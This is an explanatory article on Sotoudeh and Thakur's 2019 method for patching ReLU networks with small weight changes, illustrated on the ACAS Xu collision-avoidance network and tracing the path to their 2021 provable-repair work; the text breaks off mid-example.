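# Aditya V. Thakur's early work on patching neural networks with small, generalizing fixes

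## The problem in 2019: correcting a trained network without retraining it

Training on examples sets a neural network's weights, the many numbers it uses to compute outputs from inputs. Patching a network means changing some of those weights after training to change its outputs in a specified way. In 2019, Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya V. Thakur of the University of California, Davis, proposed a method for finding patches that change only a handful of weights. In *Correcting Deep Neural Networks with Small, Generalizing Patches*, they tested it on a network that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. They removed a piece of bad advice from one part of the network's input space by changing five of its 13,000 weights.

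### The authors and the 2019 papers

Thakur studied ordinary programs before neural networks. Thakur earned a doctorate from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2014 under Thomas Reps, with a dissertation on machine-code analysis, abstract interpretation (computing a safe overestimate of everything a program can do) and decision procedures (algorithms that settle whether a logical formula can hold). *Curriculum Vitae* (Thakur, 2023) lists two years as a software engineer at Google before the move to Davis in 2017. Thakur advised Sotoudeh, an undergraduate there, from 2019 to 2021, and Sotoudeh has since moved to Stanford, according to Researchr's *Matthew Sotoudeh*. dblp's *Aditya V. Thakur* lists papers on program analysis starting in 2008 and papers that analyse neural networks starting only in 2019.

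Thakur now presents the two lines of work as one. The research page of the Davis Automated Reasoning Group, which Thakur leads, lists neural networks with billions of parameters alongside firmware with thousands of lines of code and operating systems with millions, as software that people must be able to trust. On this view, AI makes the work more urgent because networks make decisions in safety-critical systems and AI agents write a growing share of the code that companies deploy. Thakur's personal homepage describes the correctness of AI, and of the code it generates, as central to the research. The group's main theme for networks is modifying a trained network so that it is guaranteed to meet a specification, while changing it as little as possible. The group adopted the goal of a guarantee later; the 2019 method met as many of the user's demands as it could, but sometimes not all of them.

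The early research appears in three works. A technical report of August 2019, *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application to Understanding, Verifying, and Patching Networks*, presents the general method and three uses for it: mapping the collision-avoidance network's advice exactly, checking network controllers over a limited number of steps, and patching. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019), from the same month, treats the simpler case of an input that moves along a straight line. It was accepted to the main programme of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, held in Vancouver that December. The reviewers had some doubts about its significance but came to see a clear potential for future use (NeurIPS, 2019).

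The paper devoted solely to patching came last, at a NeurIPS workshop called "Safety and Robustness in Decision Making", which NeurIPS (2019) announced for 13 December. Sotoudeh is among the presenters in the official listing, NeurIPS's *Safety and Robustness in Decision-making*.

### Networks made of flat pieces

The method relies on the fact that a ReLU network, the most common kind of network, is affine as long as none of its hidden units switches on or off. An affine map multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. A ReLU network alternates affine maps with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. A hidden unit is "on" when its input is positive and "off" otherwise. While no unit switches, the network is a chain of affine maps, which is itself affine.

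The workshop paper has a small example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, three hidden units and two outputs:

h₁ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), h₂ = max(0, x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₂)

y₁ = h₁ + h₂ + h₃, y₂ = 1 − h₂ − h₃

Suppose both inputs are positive and x₂ is less than x₁ + 0.5. Then h₁ is off, the other two units are on, and the outputs are y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = 1 − x₁ − x₂. If x₂ rises past x₁ + 0.5, h₁ turns on and the formula for y₁ becomes 2x₂ − 0.5. The two formulas agree on the border, so the function has a crease there but no jump.

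Each possible combination of on and off units has its own region of input space with straight borders, usually called a linear region. Within a bounded area, these regions are polytopes, which are convex shapes with flat sides, such as polygons. Their corner points (vertices) determine them completely. A network that divides its input space this way is piecewise-linear. Convolutional and max-pooling layers, both common in image recognition, preserve this property.

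A classification network usually picks the class with the largest output. In the region just described, the two outputs are equal along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5, so the border between the two classes is straight there. It bends only where it passes into another region.

### ACAS Xu

The aircraft network belongs to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first worked out the best manoeuvre for each situation in a huge grid and stored the manoeuvres' scores in a table. The table originally took hundreds of gigabytes. Even after thinning by a factor of 180, it held 600 million numbers and took more than 2GB, too much for certified avionics hardware. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000.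 In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency because it smooths between grid points.

A later version replaced the single network with 45 small ones, each for one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Five inputs remain:

- the distance to the intruder
- the angle to the intruder, relative to the direction in which the aircraft (the "ownship") is flying
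- the intruder's heading, relative to the same direction
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed

There are also five outputs, one for each advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. Six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units connect the inputs to the outputs. The network has 13,000 weights, not counting the added constants: 250 into the first hidden layer, 2,500 between each hidden layer and the next, and 250 into the outputs. It was already tiny by the standards of 2019, but it was still a test case for the tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

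### Finding an error and correcting it

Simulation can cover millions of encounters, but the inputs are continuous, so it can't test them all. Verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, uses a solver to search for an input that violates the property. Any input it finds is a concrete example of the failure. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds throughout the region examined.

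They tried ten properties on the ACAS Xu networks. They proved that none of the 42 networks tested for one property would advise "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead. Another property, tested on a single network, required that after a "weak left" with a large vertical separation, the network either repeat that advice or advise "clear of conflict". The solver found a counterexample after about 11 hours. A third property failed in 35 networks, but on reflection the failure turned out to be acceptable behaviour, so a person still has to judge whether a violation is a fault.

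When verification finds a fault in a network, it offers, in the words of Sotoudeh and Thakur, "no recourse except to try and retrain the system". Retraining needs training data, which whoever finds the fault may not have. It works on a finite number of points, so getting every example right doesn't guarantee correct behaviour at the points in between. It can also change any weight in the network, which can affect behaviour that nobody meant to change. Two years later, in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) still started from this gap, contrasting the many techniques for finding unsafe behaviour with their own problem of what to do next.

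Sebastian Kauschke and colleagues had already used the word "patching" in 2018 for image classifiers whose input data had drifted away from what they were trained on. Their approach leaves the original network unchanged and adds a decision tree that predicts when the network will be wrong, along with a new model that takes over from all or part of it in those cases. In *Towards Neural Network Patching* (2018), Kauschke and David Hermann Lehmann studied where to attach the new model. The new model takes its input from an inner layer of the original network, called the "engagement layer", and the best choice of layer varied with the architecture. The fifth convolutional layer was best in one convolutional network, while several of the blocks they tried in a residual network were no more useful than random noise.

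This suits a classifier that has to keep up with changing data. It fits the aircraft problem less well, because the repair is a second model with its own errors, and the evidence that it works comes from a finite set of labelled images. Sotoudeh and Thakur wanted to specify what the network should do at every point in a region, and to achieve this by editing its existing weights.

### Computing the map of a slice

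For that they needed to know exactly what the network does across a region of inputs, so they used the symbolic representation. Given a network f and a bounded polytope X in its input space, this is a finite list of pairs (P₁, F₁), …, (Pₙ, Fₙ). The polytopes P₁ to Pₙ fill X and overlap only at their borders. Each Fᵢ is an affine map, and f(x) = Fᵢ(x) for every x in Pᵢ. The list therefore describes the network exactly on infinitely many inputs.

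In practice X is a two-dimensional slice of the input space, with all the other inputs held constant. The algorithm starts with the slice as one polygon and takes it through the network layer by layer. An affine layer maps a polygon to another flat polygon, so the algorithm only has to compute the new corners. At a ReLU layer, it goes through the hidden units one at a time and checks the sign of each unit's input at the corners. If the signs all agree, the unit is either on or off throughout the polygon, and the polygon stays whole. If they differ, the algorithm cuts the polygon in two along the line where the input is zero, which is where the unit switches on or off. It then processes each piece the same way at the remaining units and layers.

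Finding the place to cut takes one division. If a unit's input is q at one end of an edge and r at the other, with opposite signs, it reaches zero at a fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. The paper on straight lines gives the toy example of a network that scores loan applicants by age and income. An applicant is 20 and earns $30,000, and expects to earn $50,000 at 30. One unit's input goes from −1 to 2, so the unit switches on a third of the way along, at about 23 years and four months. The other unit's input goes from 4 to −2, so it switches off two thirds of the way along. These two cuts divide the line into three segments, and the network is affine on each. Affine maps preserve ratios along a line, so a cut found deep inside a network can be traced back to an exact point in the original input space.

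For the two-input network above, the same procedure starts with the square from −3 to 3 in both directions and cuts it along x₂ = x₁ + 0.5, then x₁ = 0, then x₂ = 0. The number of polygons goes from one to two, then four, then seven.

The definition allows X to have any number of dimensions, but the computation required limits it to two. A polygon is a list of corners in order, and a straight cut crosses its outline in two places. Regions in higher dimensions have more corners and faces, and are cut into more pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur showed that, for a straight line through l layers of d ReLU units, the number of segments grows at most in proportion to d^l. An earlier method for regions of any dimension had an upper bound of (2^d)^l, which for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network is a number with 91 digits. Actual counts are far lower than such bounds because most units do not switch within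 a given area. The algorithm for straight lines often finished within seconds, even on networks with more than 60,000 units.

The two authors were also content with two dimensions because people can look at a plane and say what should change in it. This is reasonable, but an ACAS Xu slice holds three of the five inputs constant, and a map that is exact for one pair of speeds and one relative heading gives no information about any other. Only experiments could settle whether a correction made on one slice carries over to the rest.

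### The band behind the aircraft

The usual way to picture the network's advice was to run the network on a grid of intruder positions and colour each point by advisory. The result depends on how fine the grid is, and there is no obvious way to know when it is fine enough. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared this sampling with their exact method on a head-on encounter in which only the distance to the intruder varied. Sampling missed a stretch of "strong left" that the exact method found in the middle of a long run of "weak left".

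They overlaid many such lines to get a fuller picture, with the ownship at the centre. Most of it was sensible and roughly symmetrical, with turns away from a nearby intruder on either side. But in one area behind the ownship, the network could output a "weak left" for an intruder on the left, which is a turn towards it. The two-dimensional representation then filled in the gaps between the lines and showed this area as a continuous band.

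The picture shows what the network advises, but not that a collision would follow, since a weak turn is gentle and the system issues a new advisory as the situation changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur called the behaviour unexpected and potentially dangerous, which seems about right. The band also suited their purposes because it had edges, so a person could outline it on the map and require the network to change its advisory at every point inside. But changing a weight in an ordinary ReLU network tends to shift the borders of the linear regions too, which makes the map out of date. To prevent this, they devised a modified form of the network, the frozen network, in which the borders stay fixed.

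## How a patch is computed

### Specifications and patches

The user must first write what Sotoudeh and Thakur call a patch specification, which states what the network should do and where. It is a finite list of pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ), in which each Xᵢ is a polytope in the input space and each Yᵢ is a convex set with flat sides in the output space. Every input in Xᵢ must produce an output in Yᵢ. If θ is the network's weights, a patch is a change δ to them such that the output f(x; θ + δ) lies in Yᵢ for every i and every x in Xᵢ.

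For a classifier, Yᵢ is usually the set of outputs in which one class has the highest score. In the small two-output network described earlier, class 1 is the set where y₁ ≥ y₂ and class 2 is the set where y₂ ≥ y₁. For the aircraft network, a user could outline the band behind the ownship and pair it with the outputs in which "weak right" is largest. The user can also list areas where the advice is already good and pair them with that advice, so that the patch must not change it there.

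A specification does not constrain inputs outside its polytopes. For those inputs, Sotoudeh and Thakur relied on keeping the patch small by changing few weights, each by a small amount. They hoped that a small patch would correct similar errors elsewhere without causing new ones, but this is a rule of thumb that they did not prove.

Training on sample points from each Xᵢ would again leave the points in between unchecked. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, considered a loop that trains the network, uses the exact map to find inputs that still violate the specification, and adds those inputs to the training set. They rejected it because it is slow and may never finish. The alternative is to give the demands to a solver such as Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical formulas. Three things make the problem too hard for a solver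 in its raw form:

- The network is not linear. Each hidden unit can be on or off, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units. Sotoudeh and Thakur dealt with this by fixing the on/off pattern in a frozen network.
- The demands cover infinitely many inputs. They replaced these with a finite list of key points.
- Weight changes in different layers multiply. If y = w₂(w₁x + b₁) + b₂, changing w₁ by δ₁ and w₂ by δ₂ produces a term δ₁δ₂x. They avoided such products by changing one weight at a time.

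Keeping all the changes in one layer gets rid of the products, but the problem is still NP-hard for an ordinary ReLU network, as Tao, Nawas and colleagues point out in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023). This means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

### Frozen networks

A weight in a ReLU network affects both when a unit switches on and what the unit outputs once it is on. In their 2021 paper, Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of a one-input network with a hidden unit that switches on at x = 1. Raising the unit's input weight from 1 to 2 changes the network's formula beyond that point, but it also moves the point to x = 0.5. An input of 0.7 was below the switching point and is now above it, so its output follows one formula for small changes to the weight and another for larger ones.

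Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz had separated these two roles in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity* (2019), two months before the August report. They wrote the ReLU as a gate, equal to 0 or 1, times a linear function, with both factors using the same weights. Their "gated linear unit" (GaLU) uses separate weights for each factor. They wanted to explain why training works. If the gates are random and fixed, a network with one hidden layer is linear in its remaining weights, and finding the best weights becomes a convex problem, which is much easier to analyse.

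Sotoudeh and Thakur credit the work on GaLU networks as a loose inspiration. They took the gates from a trained network instead of choosing them at random, and they kept gates and values separate in every layer. In a multilayer GaLU network, one layer's output feeds both the gates and the values of the next, so changing an early weight can still switch later units on or off.

In a frozen network, every unit has two numbers, an activation a and a value v. The activations use one set of weights, θᵃ, and the values use another, θᵛ. Both channels start from the same input, and the final values are the network's output. A hidden unit follows this rule:

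- if a ≤ 0, it outputs (0, 0)
- if a > 0, it outputs (a, v)

A value therefore passes through whenever its activation is positive, even if the value is negative, so the pair (1, −1) comes out unchanged. In the August report, Sotoudeh and Thakur call the same design a Masking Network.

Copying any ReLU network's weights into both channels converts it without changing the function it computes, because the activations and values then agree everywhere. The patch changes only θᵛ. Since the activation channel takes no input from the value channel, every unit still switches at the same inputs, and the linear regions stay where they were. No unit switches inside a region, so the value channel there is a chain of affine maps, whatever θᵛ is. A patch can change the affine map on a region, and so move the border between two classes within it.

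The drawback is that the patched network is usually no longer an ordinary ReLU network. Tao and colleagues later avoided the second channel by adding constraints that keep each unit on its chosen side of zero at the points being repaired.

### Key points

With the regions fixed, a finite number of checks can cover all the inputs in a polytope. Suppose F is an affine map and P is a polytope with vertices v₁, …, vₖ. Every point x in P is a weighted average of the vertices:

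x = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ

where none of the λs is negative and they add up to 1. Affine maps preserve weighted averages, so

F(x) = λ₁F(v₁) + … + λₖF(vₖ).

If F sends every vertex into Y, then F(x) is a weighted average of points in Y. A convex set contains all such averages, so F(x) is in Y. Conversely, if F sends all of P into Y, it sends the vertices there, because they belong to P.

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this to every linear region inside every Xᵢ and called the regions' vertices key points. The corners of Xᵢ alone would not be enough, because the network can be nonlinear between them. Freezing keeps the key points in place, so Sotoudeh and Thakur had to compute the list only once. For the aircraft network, the list often had well over 30,000 points.

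### One weight at a time

Suppose the patch changes a single value weight w by δ. Then, for every x in a given region,

f(x; θᵃ, θᵛ with w + δ) = F(x) + δ·∂f/∂w

where F is the region's affine map before the change. A derivative normally gives only an approximation that is good for small changes, but this formula is exact for a change of any size. The weight multiplies a number that arrives from earlier layers, and the later layers carry the result to the outputs through fixed affine maps. Neither that number nor those maps depend on w, so doubling δ doubles the effect. The theorem applies to weights that appear only once in the network, which leaves out the shared weights of convolutional layers.

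The August report begins with a less restrictive version, in which all the weights into one hidden unit can change together, along with its added constant. If δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are these changes for the second hidden unit of the small network, the outputs at the point (3, 0.5) are

y₁ = 3.5 + 3δ₁ + 0.5δ₂ + δ₃

y₂ = −2.5 − 3δ₁ − 0.5δ₂ − δ₃

The problem is still linear, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found that it took too much computation to solve with so many key points. They also tried using Z3 to change several weights within a layer, but it was very slow. Two years later, they returned to changing whole layers, using linear programming.

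With only one unknown, δ, each key point gives an interval of acceptable values. In the aircraft network, for example, "weak right" must be chosen over four other advisories, which gives four inequalities. Each inequality holds for all δ above some threshold or all δ below it, unless the weight has no effect on the comparison, in which case the inequality holds for every δ or for none. The values that satisfy all four form an interval, which may be empty or unbounded.

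The best δ is the one that lies in the most intervals. To find it, the algorithm sorts the interval endpoints and scans them from left to right, adding one to a count where an interval opens and subtracting one where it closes. For n constraints, the sorting takes O(n log n) time and the scan takes O(n). If several values of δ reach the highest count, the algorithm chooses the one closest to zero.

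It does this for every weight in a chosen layer, or in the whole network, and makes the single change that satisfies the most constraints. Then it repeats the process on the changed network. With 30,000 key points and a hidden layer of 2,500 weights, one round involves 75 million intervals.

The number of satisfied constraints can never fall, because δ = 0 is always an option. If the search stops when no single change raises this count, it must end, since the count can't exceed the total number of constraints. But it may end with some constraints still violated, and it may not find the best combination of changes. If two weights have to change together before anything improves, no single change helps and the search stops too early.

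The count can also rise when a change introduces new errors, such as when it fixes ten key points and breaks three, even if those three belong to an area that the user wanted to protect. The count doesn't measure area either. A large region may have no more corners than a tiny one, so a single violated constraint can represent a tiny or a sizeable part of the slice.

### A worked example

The small network from the 2019 papers can show how the search works. Its second and third hidden units output x₁ and x₂, respectively, when these are positive. Suppose the patch can change only the second hidden unit's weight on x₁, from 1 to 1 + δ. The three requirements below are illustrative and don't come from the papers. Each applies to a single point, which is a polytope with one vertex. At all three points, the first hidden unit is off and the other two are on.

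| Input | y₁ | y₂ | Required class | Acceptable δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.5) | 3.5 + 3δ | −2.5 − 3δ | 1 | δ ≥ −1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 + δ | −1 − δ | 1 | δ ≥ −1.5 |
| (0.5, 0.25) | 0.75 + 0.5δ | 0.25 − 0.5δ | 2 | δ ≤ −0.5 |

Before the patch, δ is 0 and the network gets the third point wrong. The number of demands met is one when δ is below −1.5, two from −1.5 to −1, three from −1 to −0.5, and two above −0.5. The smallest change that meets all three demands is therefore δ = −0.5. Within this region, the patch moves the border between the classes from the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 to the line 0.5x₁ + x₂ = 0.5, rotating it outwards around (0, 0.5) far enough to reach (0.5, 0.25).

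The change is only just large enough, since both outputs at that point are now 0.5. Choosing the smallest δ typically has this result. Unless no change is needed, the answer is at the end of an interval, where the output at some key point is exactly on the edge of that point's Y. The definition allows ties, so a user who wants a margin has to specify one. For instance, requiring y₂ to exceed y₁ by at least 0.1 at the third point changes the answer to −0.6.

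A fourth demand, class 2 at (1, 0.75), would require δ ≤ −1.25. That conflicts with δ ≥ −1, so no value of this weight satisfies all four demands. Three of them hold when δ is between −1.5 and −1.25 or between −1 and −0.5. The sweep again returns −0.5, the closest of these values to zero. In the next round, changing the weight between x₂ and the third hidden unit from 1 to 0 satisfies all four demands, two of them as ties.

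### Jumps at the borders

Freezing complicates the key-point argument because it can introduce jumps in the network's function. An ordinary ReLU unit outputs zero at the moment it switches on, so the function bends there but does not jump. A frozen unit switches on when its activation passes zero, but a patch may have moved its value away from zero at that point.

Suppose a unit switches on at x = 1, and a patch to its added constant makes its value x − 1 + δ when the unit is on. Its output then jumps from 0 to δ at x = 1. If the network simply outputs this value, its function now has the same jump.

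Suppose the specification requires an output of at least 0 for every x from 1 to 1.5, and δ is −0.3. At x = 1 the activation is exactly zero, so the unit is off and the output is 0. At x = 1.5 the output is 0.2. Both endpoints satisfy the specification, but the patched network violates it everywhere between 1 and 1.3. At x = 1.1, for example, the output is −0.2. To detect the violation, the check has to evaluate x = 1 with the affine map that applies to the right of the border, F(x) = x − 1.3, which gives −0.3.

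Each vertex therefore needs a separate check for every region it borders, using that region's own affine map. Sotoudeh and Thakur state the theorem this way in the August report, with Fᵢ(v) for each region Pᵢ. In the workshop paper, they instead write f(v), the network's actual output at the vertex, and the example above is a counterexample to that wording. Their formula for the constraints is closer to correct because it takes the starting output from a region's affine map. However, it still uses the derivative of f at the vertex, which can depend on the side from which one approaches.

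Sotoudeh and Thakur clarify in Appendix B of the 2021 paper that each vertex should be stored with the region it represents, and that the derivative should use the on/off pattern inside that region. The same point can then appear several times in the list. In their one-input example, the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 crosses a border at 1, so it has four key points: 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5.

Many patches cause no jump. In the worked example, the second hidden unit switches on where x₁ = 0, and the changed weight multiplies x₁, so the change contributes nothing at the border. Changing the weight from x₂ to the same unit by δ would instead make the unit's value jump by δx₂ along the line x₁ = 0. Changes to the final affine layer never cause jumps, because the hidden units keep their original values.

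### Running cost

A frozen network has two channels, so running it could take twice as much computation as running the original. It takes much less than that when the channels share most of their weights, because the program only has to track the differences between them.

If the patch changes one weight in the last affine layer before the final ReLU layer, the value and activation of a single unit differ, by δ times the weight's input. Computing this takes one extra multiplication and addition. Sotoudeh and Thakur patched this layer for two of their three specifications on the aircraft network. For the other, they patched the last layer, which has no ReLU after it, so no extra computation was needed. Patching an early layer would take more computation, because one altered unit there can affect all 50 units in the next layer, and from then on the program has to compute most of the second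 channel in full.

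## What the 2019 experiments showed

Sotoudeh and Thakur claimed that their method produces "highly effective and generalizing patches" with very few weight changes. An effective patch makes the network meet the specification on the slice the user has drawn on. A generalizing patch also corrects the same fault at speeds and headings the specification doesn't cover. They wrote that a person could patch one two-dimensional slice and the correction would carry over automatically to the full five-dimensional input space.

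### Why a small patch might generalize

They expected this because of over-fitting, in which a model matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. A patch could over-fit a slice in the same way. With thousands of weights to adjust, it could meet every requirement on the slice through changes that make no sense elsewhere. A patch that changes a few weights by small amounts is less able to do this.

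Expecting small patches to generalize is a sensible rule of thumb, but no theorem supports it, and a small change to a weight can change the network's behaviour a lot. The search also uses size only to break ties, so it ranks a large change that fixes one extra key point above a tiny one. Whether the patches generalize therefore had to be tested by experiment.

### Three patches to one network

Sotoudeh and Thakur used the ACAS Xu network in which they had found the band behind the aircraft. They wrote three specifications for it:

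- "Pockets" removes patches of "strong left" and "strong right" from areas where the network otherwise advises a weak turn.
- "Bands" removes the "weak left" advice behind the aircraft and to its left.
- "Symmetry" lowers the border between "strong left" and "strong right" to make it symmetrical.

Symmetry is the most demanding of these because it requires moving one of the main borders on the map. It also has the least obvious connection to safety, since a lopsided border isn't dangerous in itself.

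For each specification, they made five weight changes, one at a time, and then mapped the patched network's advice on the same slice. They also mapped it on a second slice, in which both aircraft flew 50 km/h (about 27 knots) faster. The search didn't use this second slice, so it tested whether the patches generalized.

The computation took seconds on a rented Amazon server, limited to 16 processor cores and 16GB of memory. *SyReNN* (2021), their paper on the software, reports about 10 seconds to compute the map for a patch. In the August report, they mapped eight ACAS Xu slices, which had between 30,769 and 38,965 linear regions each, in 10 to 13 seconds per slice. They compared this with DeepPoly, a tool that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs instead of exact values. DeepPoly took more than two minutes per slice when they divided the slice into 10,000 pieces, and its map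 was still imprecise. The extended version of *SyReNN*, by Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur, reports about a tenth of a second for the exact maps, using newer software and a different machine.

Finding each weight change took longer than computing the map in two of the three cases. It took an average of 23.6 seconds for Pockets, 15.9 for Bands and 4.7 for Symmetry. Finding all five changes took about two minutes for Pockets and less than half a minute for Symmetry. The times for Pockets varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 15.2 seconds.

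### Results on the patched slice

Sotoudeh and Thakur reported the percentage of constraints that the network met before and after the five changes. The starting percentages are high because a specification can also cover areas where the advice is already good. For Pockets and Bands, the network met 99.6% of the constraints before any changes.

The share of violations that the patch removed is a more informative measure. For Bands, unmet constraints on the patched slice fell from 0.4% to 0.02%, a reduction of 95%. The table gives the reduction for every case. These figures are approximate because the published percentages are rounded, and they are net of any new violations.

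| Specification | Patched slice: constraints met | Violations removed | Faster slice: constraints met | Violations removed | Mean seconds per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pockets | 99.6% → 99.994% | 98.5% | 99.3% → 99.7% | 57% | 23.6 |
| Bands | 99.6% → 99.98% | 95% | 99.7% → 99.8% | 33% | 15.9 |
| Symmetry | 88.5% → 97.0% | 74% | 88.9% → 95.6% | 60% | 4.7 |

On the patched slice, the results for Pockets and Bands are very good. If the Pockets specification produced 33,000 constraints, a typical number for this network, meeting 99.994% of them would leave only two unmet. The final percentage also limits how much damage the patch can have done in the areas the specification covers, because it counts new errors there as well as old ones. The pictures also show the offending pockets disappearing from the map.

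Still, none of the three patches met its specification in full. One failed key point voids the guarantee for a whole area, so the guarantee covers only the linear regions whose corners all pass. Even there, it holds only up to rounding error, because the software uses floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers to a limited precision. According to the notes to the public code, 95616ARG's *SyReNN*, this can slightly misplace the corners, and exact results may differ between machines. For users who need certainty, *SyReNN* suggests rechecking the results with higher-precision numbers.

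Symmetry fell well short, with 3% of its constraints still unmet. Five changes may have been too few, or the search may have got stuck where no single change could help. There may also have been no change to the chosen layer that could satisfy all the constraints at once. Sotoudeh and Thakur didn't run the experiments that would distinguish between these explanations, such as letting the search continue until it stopped by itself.

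The 2021 paper on the software presents the same three patches, with pictures but no new percentages. It describes the patching tool as computing a network that maps "all points" in each region as specified, which is a stronger claim than the 2019 figures support. In the extended version, the authors replaced these patches with examples of the later method, provable repair.

### Results on the faster slice

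The patches also helped on the faster slice, but less. The Pockets patch removed nearly all the violations on the slice it was made for, but only a little over half on the faster one. The gap was smaller for the Symmetry patch, which removed 74% on its own slice and 60% on the faster one. For Pockets, changing a single weight was enough to remove an out-of-place area of "strong left" from the faster slice.

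Rounding makes some of these figures very uncertain. The original percentages are consistent with a reduction of 46% to 67% for Pockets, and of almost zero to 57% for Bands. The Bands range is so wide because the change from 99.7% to 99.8% is about as small as the table can show. Only the Symmetry figure is precise, at 60% to 61%.

This is awkward because the band was the workshop paper's main example. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote in the introduction that the patch would still remove the band if the aircraft flew faster. They may be right about the visible band, since the number of key points is a poor guide to area, but the published percentages are weak evidence for the claim.

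Sotoudeh and Thakur also reported a side effect. After the Symmetry patch, the network advised "strong right" in a small area of the faster slice where it had previously advised "weak left". Whether this would be dangerous depends on where the intruder is, but small patches were supposed to avoid this kind of unexpected behaviour. They said that patching was not a "silver bullet" and left the problem to future work.

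The same patch raised the share of constraints met on the faster slice from 88.9% to 95.6%, so a large overall improvement can hide a new fault. The researchers could see this fault because they had mapped the slice, but they mapped only one of infinitely many slices for each patch.

### What the experiments left untested

The faster slice was close to the original, with the same relative heading and both speeds higher by the same modest amount. A patch that works there may well work at nearby speeds, but the test gives little information about an intruder crossing from the side, and even less about the whole five-dimensional input space. A stronger test would have used many slices, chosen at random or far from the first.

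The experiments also covered only one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network has its own weights, so a patch for one doesn't transfer to the others. Correcting the whole system would require finding and patching each network's faults separately.

The experiments also didn't compare patching with fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a network on a small set of new examples. Sotoudeh and Thakur had rejected training because it offers no guarantee, but their own patches also left some constraints unmet, so comparing the two methods partly required testing. They could have fine-tuned the network on points from the same regions and counted the violations on both slices. Without that test, it's hard to say whether 57% or 60% is a good result for generalization.

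The experiments also didn't compare small patches with large ones. If over-fitting is the danger, a patch that changes hundreds of weights should do better than a small one on its own slice and worse on others. The trials with Z3 changed several weights at once, but the paper doesn't report how well any resulting patches generalized. The experiments therefore show that some small patches generalize to some extent, but not that they do so because they are small.

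Finally, the experiments did not measure damage separately. The percentage of constraints met combines faults that the patch should fix with good advice that it should preserve, and it excludes everything outside the specification. A clearer design would measure generalization on new inputs where the original network makes the same kind of mistake, and drawdown, the accuracy lost after patching, on new inputs that the original network handles correctly. Sotoudeh and Thakur adopted this design in 2021, along with fine-tuning baselines.

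Given these gaps, their description of the results as "extremely promising" seems fair for correcting a chosen slice. For generalization it is too strong.

### What "five of 13,000 weights" means

Five weights are about 0.04% of the total, but the patch was a tiny edit to the original network in only one of the three cases. In that case, Sotoudeh and Thakur patched the last layer. Its weights don't affect when any unit switches on, so the user can copy the new weights into the original network and get an ordinary ReLU network that behaves exactly like the patched one.

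They didn't say which specification they patched this way. Symmetry seems most likely, because its search was by far the quickest and the last layer has only a tenth as many weights to try as the one before it. But a specification with fewer key points would also shorten the search, so the search times aren't conclusive.

In the other two cases, they patched value weights in the second-to-last layer, so the frozen network also has to keep the old weights for its activations. If the user replaced the original network's weights with the new ones, the switching points would move and the guarantees would no longer apply.

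The patched network needs negligible extra computation, but it is no longer a standard network. The software on the aircraft would have to support frozen units, and a verification tool designed for ReLU networks, such as Reluplex, would have to be modified to check it. In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur still listed converting such a network back into a standard one as future work.

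## From patches to provable repair

In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced the search for a good patch with a method that either returns a network meeting every requirement in the specification or proves that no change to the chosen layer can produce one. They called this provable repair and released the software as PRDNN.

Much of PRDNN's method dates from 2019. PRDNN keeps the key points and the two-channel network, which Sotoudeh and Thakur renamed from a frozen network to a decoupled network. The code that computes the linear regions had become a separate tool, SyReNN, which PRDNN uses on lines for large networks and on two-dimensional slices for medium-sized ones.

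### Solving for a whole layer

The 2019 search changed one weight at a time and satisfied as many constraints as possible, whereas PRDNN changes all the weights in a layer together and requires every constraint to hold.

These two changes depend on each other. In their slow 2019 trials with Z3, Sotoudeh and Thakur had also changed several weights in a layer, but they still searched for the largest set of constraints that could all hold at once. That requires choosing which constraints to give up, and with many unknowns there are far too many combinations to try. If every constraint must hold, the problem becomes a linear program, in which the solver finds numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities and make a linear function of them as small as possible. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and industrial solvers do it well.

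The 2021 paper has an example with one input, x, and three hidden units. The output is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The specification requires the first output to be between −1 and −0.8, and the second to be between −0.2 and 0. Let Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the value weights from x to the second and third hidden units, and Δ₄ the change to the third unit's added constant. Then

output at 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

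output at 1.5 = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

To meet the first demand, Δ₂ must be at least 0.6. That lowers the second output to −1.9, so Δ₃ and Δ₄ must raise it by at least 1.7.

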